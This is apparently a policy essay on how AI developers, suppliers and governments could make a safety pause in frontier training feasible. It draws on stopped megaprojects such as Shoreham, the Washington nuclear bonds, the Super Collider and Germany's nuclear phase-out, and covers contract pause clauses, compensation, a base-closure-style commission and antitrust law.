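The companies in these cases said they had cancelled, reduced or delayed projects because of power, permits, money or demand. None cited concerns about AI safety. Stated reasons can be misleading, as Crusoe's and SoftBank's explanations show. But a company with safety concerns had little reason to hide them by autumn 2026, when the heads of several leading developers were publicly calling for a slower pace.

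OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training for safety reasons in 2026, and neither has said it cancelled a data centre or a compute contract as a result. Anthropic's disclosed commitments grew by $5.5 billion in November, the month it announced its delay. A developer that pauses for a few weeks has no reason to give up capacity it will soon want again. So far, nobody has tested how landlords, lenders and suppliers would respond if a developer asked to leave a signed contract because its next model was too dangerous to build.

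## Large projects stopped late for safety or political reasons

Outside AI, people have stopped large projects after investors or taxpayers had spent billions on them, sometimes over safety concerns. Flyvbjerg's database of finished projects leaves these cases out. *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2023) covers 30 large projects that were permanently stopped during construction, 18 of them nuclear. Few had a single cause. Social or political opposition was the most common main reason, followed by financial distress, and a government almost always made the final decision.

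The sample includes only projects that stopped, so it can't show how often projects stop. It may also overstate the role of governments. The sample includes two unfinished reactors in South Carolina, which their owners abandoned in 2017 after reviewing the cost of completing them.

### A finished reactor on Long Island

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private electricity company east of New York City, announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1965 and expected to pay $65 million to $75 million for it. LILCO eventually spent $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in borrowing costs, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996).

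Opponents of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island fought it over evacuation. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required nuclear operators to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. Anyone driving off Long Island had to go through New York City. In February 1983, when Shoreham was nearly complete, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the county could not be evacuated safely, and the county stopped taking part in planning with the plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO). Mario Cuomo, who had been governor for less than two months, told state officials not to approve any plan that LILCO sponsored. The county and the state had no power over nuclear licences, but LILCO needed their cooperation on an evacuation plan to get one.

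LILCO kept going, with the Reagan administration's support. In August 1985 it ran the reactor at up to 5% of full power, because it expected a full licence and thought waiting would add to the cost. Even that test made parts of the plant radioactive, which made closing it more expensive. Dismantling the plant later cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the fuel another $115 million. In 1986 federal officials approved an evacuation plan that LILCO had written without local help. But the Chernobyl disaster that April had frightened many residents. In Newsday's polls, opposition to Shoreham on Long Island rose from 43% in 1981 to 74% in 1986.

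Delay hurt LILCO because the company was paying interest on a plant that earned nothing. It needed $575 million in 1989 to repay debts and maintain its network, but its operations were bringing in only $235 million a year, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO*. The state had also created an agency with the power to take over the company, and LILCO's directors rejected three offers from the agency in the spring of 1988.

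LILCO and the state agreed in principle in May 1988 and signed a final settlement in February 1989. LILCO promised never to run Shoreham and to hand it to the state agency for $1. In return, the state let it raise electricity rates by about 5% a year for three years, with smaller increases to follow, so that it could recover financially. LILCO closed the plant even though the NRC, the federal safety regulator, had voted 4 to 0 in April 1989 to license it for full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*.

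LILCO's shareholders bore $1.4 billion of Shoreham's cost because the state's utility regulator blamed that part on bad management. They also went five years without dividends. Customers took on the other $4.2 billion over 40 years, or roughly $4,000 each. In 1994 the plant added $424 to the average household's electricity bills. The settlement closed the plant and rescued the company, and many residents called it a "sweetheart deal".

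Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used the Shoreham nuclear plant to study how escalation ends. They found support for their theory of the stages of escalation, and they credited the final exit to the negotiated agreement with the state. New management had not been enough, as the chairman LILCO appointed in 1984 kept trying to open the plant for another four years. This fits the theory, because by then the project had become part of the organisation. By 1988 LILCO might not have survived further delay, and the state was offering terms that would let it survive closing the plant.

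### Take-or-pay contracts that a court voided

The Washington Public Power Supply System was a consortium of public utilities in Washington State that set out to build five nuclear plants. It sold $2.25 billion of bonds for plants 4 and 5, secured only by take-or-pay contracts with 88 utilities in six states. People called these contracts "hell or high water" deals, according to Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder*. Repaying the bonds with interest would cost about $7.2 billion, as the Washington Supreme Court noted, or an average of $82 million per utility.

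In 1981 the consortium's managing director, who had taken over the year before, recommended pausing construction of the two plants for six to twelve months. Costs had soared, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. The consortium abandoned both plants in early 1982, less than a year after the recommendation.

The utilities now owed billions for plants they would never use, and many looked for a way out. In April 1983 officials and utilities agreed on a tentative plan to prevent a default, but so many parties had to approve it that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983) judged the plan unlikely to succeed.

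Two months later the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utility districts had never had the legal power to sign the contracts. According to the magazine Financial History (2022), the court reasoned that the law allowed the utilities to buy electricity, but the contracts instead committed them to pay for a plant's capacity to produce it and to guarantee bonds for a plant they did not own. A court can treat a contract as void if a public body had no power to sign it, even if lenders have relied on it.

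The utilities stopped paying, and that summer Chemical Bank, which represented the bondholders, demanded repayment. The consortium defaulted on the whole $2.25 billion, the largest default in US history according to The Christian Science Monitor. Bondholders later recovered roughly $700 million through lawsuits, less than a third of what they had lent. The consortium still supplies electricity, now as Energy Northwest.

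OpenAI and Anthropic could not use this defence, because ordinary companies have a general power to sign contracts. A city-owned utility or a state fund that joined an AI project might be able to. The utilities' change of interest is more relevant to AI, because it shows that binding contracts can hold a coalition together while a project is running and split it when the project stops. The take-or-pay contracts gave 88 utilities a reason to want the plants finished during construction, and then a reason to fight the bondholders once construction stopped.

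### The collider that Texas won

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that American physicists planned to build in a 54-mile underground ring. President Reagan approved it in 1987 at an estimated cost of $4.4 billion. Nearly every state applied to host it, and officials received 43 proposals, according to KIII, a Texas television station. Texas won in 1988.

Support for the Superconducting Super Collider may well have narrowed after the government chose a site in Texas, because the other 49 states could no longer win it. The physicist Steven Weinberg later recalled a senator's prediction that only two senators would support the collider once the site was chosen. Most senators were still voting for it in the autumn of 1993, but the House turned against it. Over the same years the price rose to $5.9 billion and then $8.3 billion, as Physics Today reported, and to about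 $11 billion by 1993. That would have lost the project votes wherever the site was, so we can't tell from the voting record how much the choice of Texas mattered.

The collider's supporters also failed to find partners abroad. They had counted on $2.6 billion from foreign governments and Texas. According to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was*, the foreign money never came, and by the time the project ended, Texas had paid $400 million of the $900 million it had promised. Foreign partners might have made cancellation harder, as international agreements did for the Dutch high-speed railway.

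Poor management made things worse. The project never fully adopted a system for tracking costs and schedules, so large overruns stayed hidden. Riordan (2016) argues in *A bridge too far* that the project was more than American particle physicists could manage and that a smaller collider would have been much easier to achieve. Scientists in other fields had also objected to the cost, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*.

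The House first voted to end the Superconducting Super Collider in June 1992, but the Senate saved it. In October 1993 the House again voted to end it, by a large majority, and the Senate agreed. Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reported that President Clinton, who had wanted to keep the collider, signed the bill and called the cancellation "a serious loss" to science. By then, builders had dug 14 miles of tunnel, and the project employed about 2,000 people. Congress redirected the $640 million it had set aside for that year's construction to dismantling the site.

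Sunk costs were a weak obstacle to cancelling the collider because most of the money was still unspent. Congress gave up the $2 billion already spent and avoided spending about $9 billion more. Closing Shoreham, by contrast, saved almost nothing on construction. Safety played no part in the collider's cancellation, so the case is mainly evidence that a project can lose political support while thousands of people are working on it.

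### What Germany paid to close working reactors

Germany's nuclear reactors were legal and earning money for their owners when the government ordered them to close. Mass protests against nuclear power followed the Three Mile Island accident, according to the German broadcaster DW. In 2002 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government passed a phase-out law that capped how much more electricity each company's reactors could generate. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

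In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Chancellor Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, and the oldest German reactors shut down. Eight reactors never restarted. A new law required the rest to close by the end of 2022, but the last three closed in April 2023.

The owners of Germany's nuclear plants challenged the phase-out in court. In 2016 the constitutional court ruled that the government could end nuclear power but had to compensate the companies for some of their losses. Parliament passed a law in 2018 that offered up to €1 billion, but in 2020 the court found that the law did not meet its requirements. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, had also brought a case against Germany before an international arbitration tribunal.

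The German government and the four nuclear plant owners settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. All four dropped their lawsuits, and the closing dates stayed the same. Vattenfall's chief executive said the deal was acceptable in the end, S&P Global reported.

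The payments covered only particular losses. Greentech Media's *Germany Settles Nuclear Phase-Out Legal Disputes for $2.9B* explains that Vattenfall and RWE were paid largely for electricity they could no longer sell, while EnBW and E.ON recovered money they had invested after Merkel's government granted extra years of operation in 2010. The companies got nothing for the extra years themselves, which the government withdrew in 2011. In effect, the state paid for breaking specific promises the companies had relied on. By this reasoning, a government that ordered an AI developer to stop training might owe even less, because no government has promised any developer a fixed amount of training.

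### Who forced the stop, and when the losses were settled

The table counts the time to each stop from the first formal objection by a public body or the project's own managers.

| Project | Money involved | Time from objection to stop | Who bore most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | $5.6 billion spent | Six years, 1983 to 1989 | Customers |
| Washington plants 4 and 5 | $2.25 billion of bonds | Less than a year, 1981 to 1982 | Bondholders |
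| Super Collider | About $2 billion spent | 16 months, 1992 to 1993 | Taxpayers |
| German reactors | €2.4 billion of compensation | 21 years, 2002 to 2023, though eight stopped in 2011 | Owners and taxpayers |

A public authority forced or negotiated the stop in New York, Texas and Germany. Congress, which stopped the collider in Texas, was also paying for it. The Washington consortium stopped building on its own, and the court decided only who would bear the loss. Shoreham, the New York plant, closed even though the safety regulator favoured opening it.

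Changes of leadership helped stop some of these projects. New York had a new governor, the Washington consortium had a new managing director, and the 1992 election brought a new president and more than 100 new members of the House. *What does it take to kill a megaproject?* (Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli, 2021) also found that a change of government can end a project at an advanced stage of construction. But the House had already voted against the collider before the 1992 election, and in Germany the same chancellor who had extended the reactors' lives ordered their closure a few months later in response to a disaster abroad.

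Only Shoreham had an agreed way to share the losses before it closed. LILCO was close to getting its licence and could have refused to give up the plant, so the state had to offer terms. Germany could order its reactors to close and then argue about money for ten years. In Washington, the plan to share the losses failed more than a year after construction had stopped. An agreement on losses seems to matter most when the owner is free to refuse, as an AI developer is when the law does not require it to pause.

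### Where the comparison with AI fails

All four stops were permanent, whereas most proposals for AI are for a pause. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the Washington plants and the German reactors both stopped for good after someone had proposed or ordered a stop of a year or less. A lender to an AI project could reasonably worry that a pause would also become permanent.

Other projects did restart. Work on a new metro line in Amsterdam stopped for several months after leaks flooded the excavation and forced nearby residents to leave their homes. Politicians considered abandoning the line but decided it was too far along to stop. Juarez Cornelio and his colleagues left paused and resumed projects out of their 2023 sample, so it can't show how often a pause becomes permanent. Whether a project restarts probably depends a lot on whether it is still wanted. Amsterdam still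 wanted its metro, but the Washington utilities no longer needed so much electricity. With computing as scarce as it was in 2026, an AI developer that paused would be more like Amsterdam.

A pause in AI training should be easier than any of these stops in one respect, since developers can keep using their chips to serve customers. The state agency that took over Shoreham considered turning it into a gas-fired power station or a ferry terminal but did neither, and by April 1995 it had sold only about $873,000 of the plant's assets. The collider's tunnels are still empty. A businessman bought the site in 2006 to build a data storage centre, but that plan failed too, according to the American Physical Society's *Congress Cancels Funding for the SSC*.

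Competition makes it harder to stop a project for safety reasons. When LILCO gave up the Shoreham nuclear plant, the danger to Suffolk County ended, and no competitor could bring it back by building faster. An AI developer that stops alone can't be sure that its rivals won't create the same danger. The Superconducting Super Collider did have a rival, Europe's Large Hadron Collider, which gained most from the cancellation and later discovered the Higgs boson. American physicists joined that project, and the United States lost its lead in the field but was in no more danger. The nuclear cases are therefore evidence that people worried about safety can defeat a large coalition when stopping one project is enough to protect them.

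New York could also make LILCO's customers pay $4.2 billion over 40 years for the closure, because they had nowhere else to buy electricity. Anthropic's customers can leave, so investors or taxpayers would have to pay its suppliers. Germany's whole settlement, worth about $2.9 billion at the time, would cover only about 15 days of Anthropic's compute commitments for the year starting in September 2026.

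## Ways to keep a pause possible

Germany and the owners of its reactors needed ten years to settle who would pay for the closures. AI suppliers with loans to repay could not wait that long, so the parties would do better to agree before any pause on who would bear the losses. Developers and suppliers can do some of this in their contracts, and governments can do some by law.

### Pause clauses in compute contracts

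None of the exits Anthropic has disclosed is specific to safety. The most useful one, available from early 2027, lets Anthropic leave its SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice for any reason, including a safety pause. But SpaceXAI could then rent the chips to someone else, and Anthropic might not get them back.

A hypothetical contract worth $10 billion a year illustrates what a safety clause might cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the developer pauses for six months. The supplier can rent out half of the idle capacity if the developer pauses alone, but none of it if every developer pauses. The table shows how much more the supplier would have to charge to break even on average.

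| Clause | Who loses most in a pause | Extra price if only one pauses | Extra price if all pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments stop for up to six months | Supplier | 2.5% | 5% |
| Payments stop for up to 12 weeks | Supplier | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Developer keeps paying and gets the lost months back at the end | Developer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Developer can resell the capacity | Developer | Very little | Very little |

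Natural gas buyers with take-or-pay contracts often have a right similar to the one to recover lost months. The 1.5% figure is based on five-year-old chips renting for 30% of their original price. The 10% chance is a guess, and doubling it would double the extra price of the first three clauses. The 12-week clause would cost roughly $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion on the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes for its first year.

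Lenders care more about the worst case than the average. If the supplier's annual rent, after running costs, is 1.3 times its annual debt payments, it can lose 12 weeks of rent in a year and still pay its lenders. If every developer paused for six months, it would be $2.7 billion short of those payments. A clause allowing a 12-week pause might therefore be fairly easy to finance, and 12 weeks is twice as long as the delay Anthropic announced in November.

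Resale rights already exist on a small scale. Amazon runs a marketplace where cloud customers can resell some of their reserved capacity, and it charges sellers a 12% fee. The marketplace excludes capacity bought at a negotiated discount, which probably rules out the largest AI developers.

A supplier offering a pause clause would worry that a developer short of customers might falsely claim a safety problem in order to invoke it, so a third party would have to judge whether the pause was genuine. OpenAI and Microsoft accepted a similar arrangement in October 2025. They agreed that some of Microsoft's rights would end once a panel of independent experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The clause had nothing to do with pausing, but two companies with billions at stake were willing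 to let outsiders decide whether a model had met a threshold in their contract.

Outside evaluators who already work inside a developer would be the obvious judges. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, and suggested METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as an example. But suppliers might not trust these evaluators. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Sacks has questioned METR's independence.

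Investment deals need a different change because a pause could make Anthropic miss the targets that part of Amazon's and Google's promised money depends on. The parties could extend each deadline by the length of any safety pause, so that investors bear the delay. They could also make an instalment depend on a safety audit, which would give the developer a financial reason to get its safeguards ready.

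### When a government order excuses a company

Without a pause clause, a developer that stopped voluntarily would almost certainly still have to pay. American courts can excuse a company from a contract when an event it did not cause makes performance impracticable, but a developer that decides to stop has caused the event. Force majeure clauses usually have the same limit. New York law governs many large commercial contracts, and courts there read force majeure clauses narrowly. In 1987 the state's highest court refused to excuse a roller-skating rink operator that could no longer get the insurance its lease required, because the lease's force majeure clause did not cover that problem.

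A government order is different because the company did not choose it. Courts can excuse a company from contract duties that an order prevents it from performing, and they will not make anyone break the law. However, a developer's main duty under a compute contract is to pay, and an order to stop training doesn't prevent payment. Amazon's and Microsoft's standard cloud agreements excuse both sides for events beyond their control, except for payments. Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their own terms, which may be more generous. Oracle's notice at Project Jupiter suggests otherwise, since Oracle reportedly still has to cover the debt costs.

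Courts faced a similar problem in 2020, when governors closed shops and restaurants and tenants disputed their rent. A federal judge in New York ruled that the clothing company Gap still owed rent on a closed Manhattan store. A bankruptcy judge in Chicago reduced the rent of a restaurant that could sell takeaway food but not seat customers. Its lease excused delays caused by government orders, and the judge cut the rent to 25% because the kitchen took up about a quarter of the space.

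Serving customers also took about a quarter of Anthropic's computing budget in the first half of 2026. If a court treated research chips like the restaurant's closed dining room, an order to stop training would excuse about three quarters of the developer's computing bill. I doubt many courts would, because a developer can switch research chips to serving customers, whereas the restaurant could not cook in its dining room.

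Who bears the loss would also depend on who received the order. An order to Anthropic would probably leave it owing its suppliers their minimum payments. If the government instead told Google or Amazon to stop supplying computing for training, the loss would move to them, because Anthropic's suppliers collect those payments only as they deliver.

Suppliers could also argue that the developer foresaw the order. In June 2026 Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A supplier that signed with Anthropic after that could say the company knew the risk and accepted it. New contracts could avoid this argument by stating what happens to payments if a government limits training.

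### Compensation for owners

If the government ordered a pause, it would not necessarily owe compensation to investors who lost money. In October 1942 it ordered American gold mines to close so that miners could move to metals needed for the war, and it lifted the order in 1945. The mine owners sued for compensation, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1958, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. Owners of idle data centres might have no better claim, in which case they would be paid only if Congress chose to pay them.

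Congress could collect the money before a pause through a levy on every large compute contract. Customers would find it hard to escape the levy by changing developers, since all developers would pay it. A 1% levy on the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for would raise $14 billion over the life of the contracts. That would be enough for a short pause, since it would cover about ten weeks of Anthropic's payments at the current rate, or rather less if the fund also had to help OpenAI's suppliers.

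### What the base-closure commissions did

Members of Congress fought to protect military bases in their districts, and after Congress tightened the rules in 1977 the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade. Congress overcame its own resistance by creating independent commissions, first in 1988 and then under a 1990 law. The defence secretary proposed a list of bases to close, and the commission held hearings and could change it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. Once accepted, the list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting all of it.

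Congress had to accept or reject each list of military base closures as a whole, so no member could save one base by trading votes over another. Congress rejected none of the five lists between 1988 and 2005. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking the fifth.

The commissions did not remove politics entirely. In 2005 the commission spared Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota after the state's politicians campaigned for it. In 1995 President Clinton tried to keep jobs at two large bases in California and Texas by bringing in private contractors. This angered Republicans, who refused another round for years. The commission expected the 2005 round to cost $21 billion, but it cost about $35 billion. The Pentagon asked for another round several times in the 2010s, and Congress refused.

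Congress could apply the base-closure model to AI by letting a commission set training limits for all large developers at once, with no exemptions for single companies. Limits approved by the president would take effect unless Congress blocked them, so a developer that wanted to remove one would have to persuade both houses of Congress and usually the president too. This would reverse the advantage that developers have in blocking new laws. The commission could do little under a president who opposed slowing down. The 2005 round of base closures took about six months from the Pentagon's list to the final closures becoming law, which is too slow for an emergency but fast enough for limits that developers have not yet reached.

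The Pentagon wanted to close military bases and save the money. A training limit lacks that advantage because no American agency's budget benefits when a developer stops training.

### Slowing down together

The main drawback of a pause is usually that a developer may lose customers, and a joint pause would reduce that risk. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to stop training their largest models for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it but no developer stopped. The 2026 proposals came from inside the industry and mostly asked for less than the letter did.

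In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, this would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, check that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

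In late July, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios. A later report by the think tank IFP recommended that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. That work would take time, so it makes sense to begin before anyone needs a pause.

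In September six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it was voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei's plan is also milder than a pause. In his November essay he still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and asked for legal speed limits that would prevent AI from improving itself without human control.

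On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say such limits are necessary to keep people in control, but also argue that developers must keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in AI's ability.

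Limits like these need a measure that all developers share. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A perplexity of eight means roughly that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors.

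Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with the company's figures and an offer to work on shared measures. But perplexity describes a model only as it is after pretraining. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete system for pacing AI would have to make up for.

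An early estimate suggests that AI capabilities would keep improving under a limit on perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as the overall trend, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, capping perplexity could at best halve the speed of progress.

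That weakness would make the cap easier for an investor coalition to accept. Developers would still want chips for reinforcement learning and for serving customers, so suppliers would keep most of their sales. A halt to all research computing would slow AI more and cost suppliers much more. Developers and suppliers will probably agree most readily to limits that keep the chips in use.

### The antitrust obstacle

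Competitors that agree to pause together may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering justifications. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop making new products.

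Felstead explains how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design, using the coordinated pausing scheme that AI governance researchers proposed in 2023. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. The risk is highest if developers sign a formal contract to pause, and falls in between if each signs separately with the same auditor. The features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

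Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic AI risks, but a developer would have to spend years in litigation to find out. It could also face triple damages and suits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal policy.

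According to Constantin, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and that they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". But an agreement between those two companies is close to the version that Felstead thinks most dangerous. Sacks chairs the president's council of science advisers, but his opinion would not bind a court, a state or a private plaintiff.

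Developers and governments have several ways round the problem:

- **Separate limits.** Each developer can adopt limits on its own and publish them. Pachocki's idea of common limits, as Kaplan describes it, works like this. Nothing stops a developer from dropping its limits later.
- **Official guidance.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants them to cover safety pauses. Guidance would reassure company lawyers but would not stop private lawsuits.
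- **Government-sponsored agreements.** The Defense Production Act lets the government organise voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies an antitrust defence. The government used it during the pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.
- **A statute.** If Congress required all developers to stop at a stated threshold, they would be obeying the law, not conspiring.

Companies can also lobby together for such a statute without much antitrust risk, because courts protect joint petitions to the government. Besides solving the antitrust problem, a statute would provide the official order that a developer might need to reduce its computing bill, and it would bind competitors that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. In June, Felstead thought a statute was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Democrats' victory in November has made it more likely.

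### Investors who might want a slowdown

Sacks has called a slowdown good business for the labs. The argument is that companies in a race spend heavily only because their rivals do, so they could all earn more if everyone spent less. Reed Albergotti similarly suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on the biggest models may not be the best way to sell them.

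In 1969, cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on American television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust suits. Congress instead banned the advertising from January 1971. The companies spent less on advertising that year and their profits rose. They also benefited because broadcasters no longer had to run as many free anti-smoking messages. But cigarette advertising mostly moved smokers from one brand to another, whereas better AI models have brought in new customers, so AI companies would give up more growth by pausing.

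A slowdown might also protect the companies already in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Amodei called for one while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt Anthropic's competitors. If gaining an advantage were the only motive, Anthropic should have waited for rules that bound everyone. It delayed its next training run in November without such rules, though the delay was short.

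Share prices on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay, fit the idea that some investors want a slowdown. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79%, while technology fell 1.67% and industrial companies fell 1.44%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Individual American shares split in the same way. In Asia and Europe, 凤凰网 reported, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6% and ASML, which makes chip-making machines, fell more than 4%. It reported that the electrical suppliers Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric fell too.

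Compute contracts may turn potential supporters of a slowdown into opponents. Alphabet can cut its spending in a slowdown, but a developer bound by take-or-pay contracts must pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it. A slowdown would therefore benefit Alphabet's investors much more than the developer's.

When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, Heath (2026) thought a listed company would probably have seen a strong market reaction. But when Anthropic, already listed, announced its delay in November, its shares rose. Technology shares fell after the midterms, when investors expected fewer data centres. Investors seem to dislike limits on construction more than a short delay in training, though two events are too few to be sure.

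Better evidence may come in 2027 if Congress debates legal limits on AI training. If such a bill suddenly became more likely to pass on a day when oil prices and interest rates were steady, changes in the share prices of Anthropic, Alphabet and Nvidia would show what shareholders expected from a slowdown that applied to every company. Changes in the prices of suppliers' bonds would show the expectations of lenders, who have less to gain than shareholders if an AI company grows quickly. Lobbying would also help show why investors support a slowdown, because those who want one only to protect the leading companies would probably support limits that keep out new competitors and oppose any that also restrict the leaders' prices.

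Developers could also estimate how much a pause would cost suppliers and lenders by asking what they would charge for a contract clause allowing one. A supplier that expected to lose a lot of money in a pause would ask for a large premium, while one that thought it could easily rent the chips to someone else would ask for very little.
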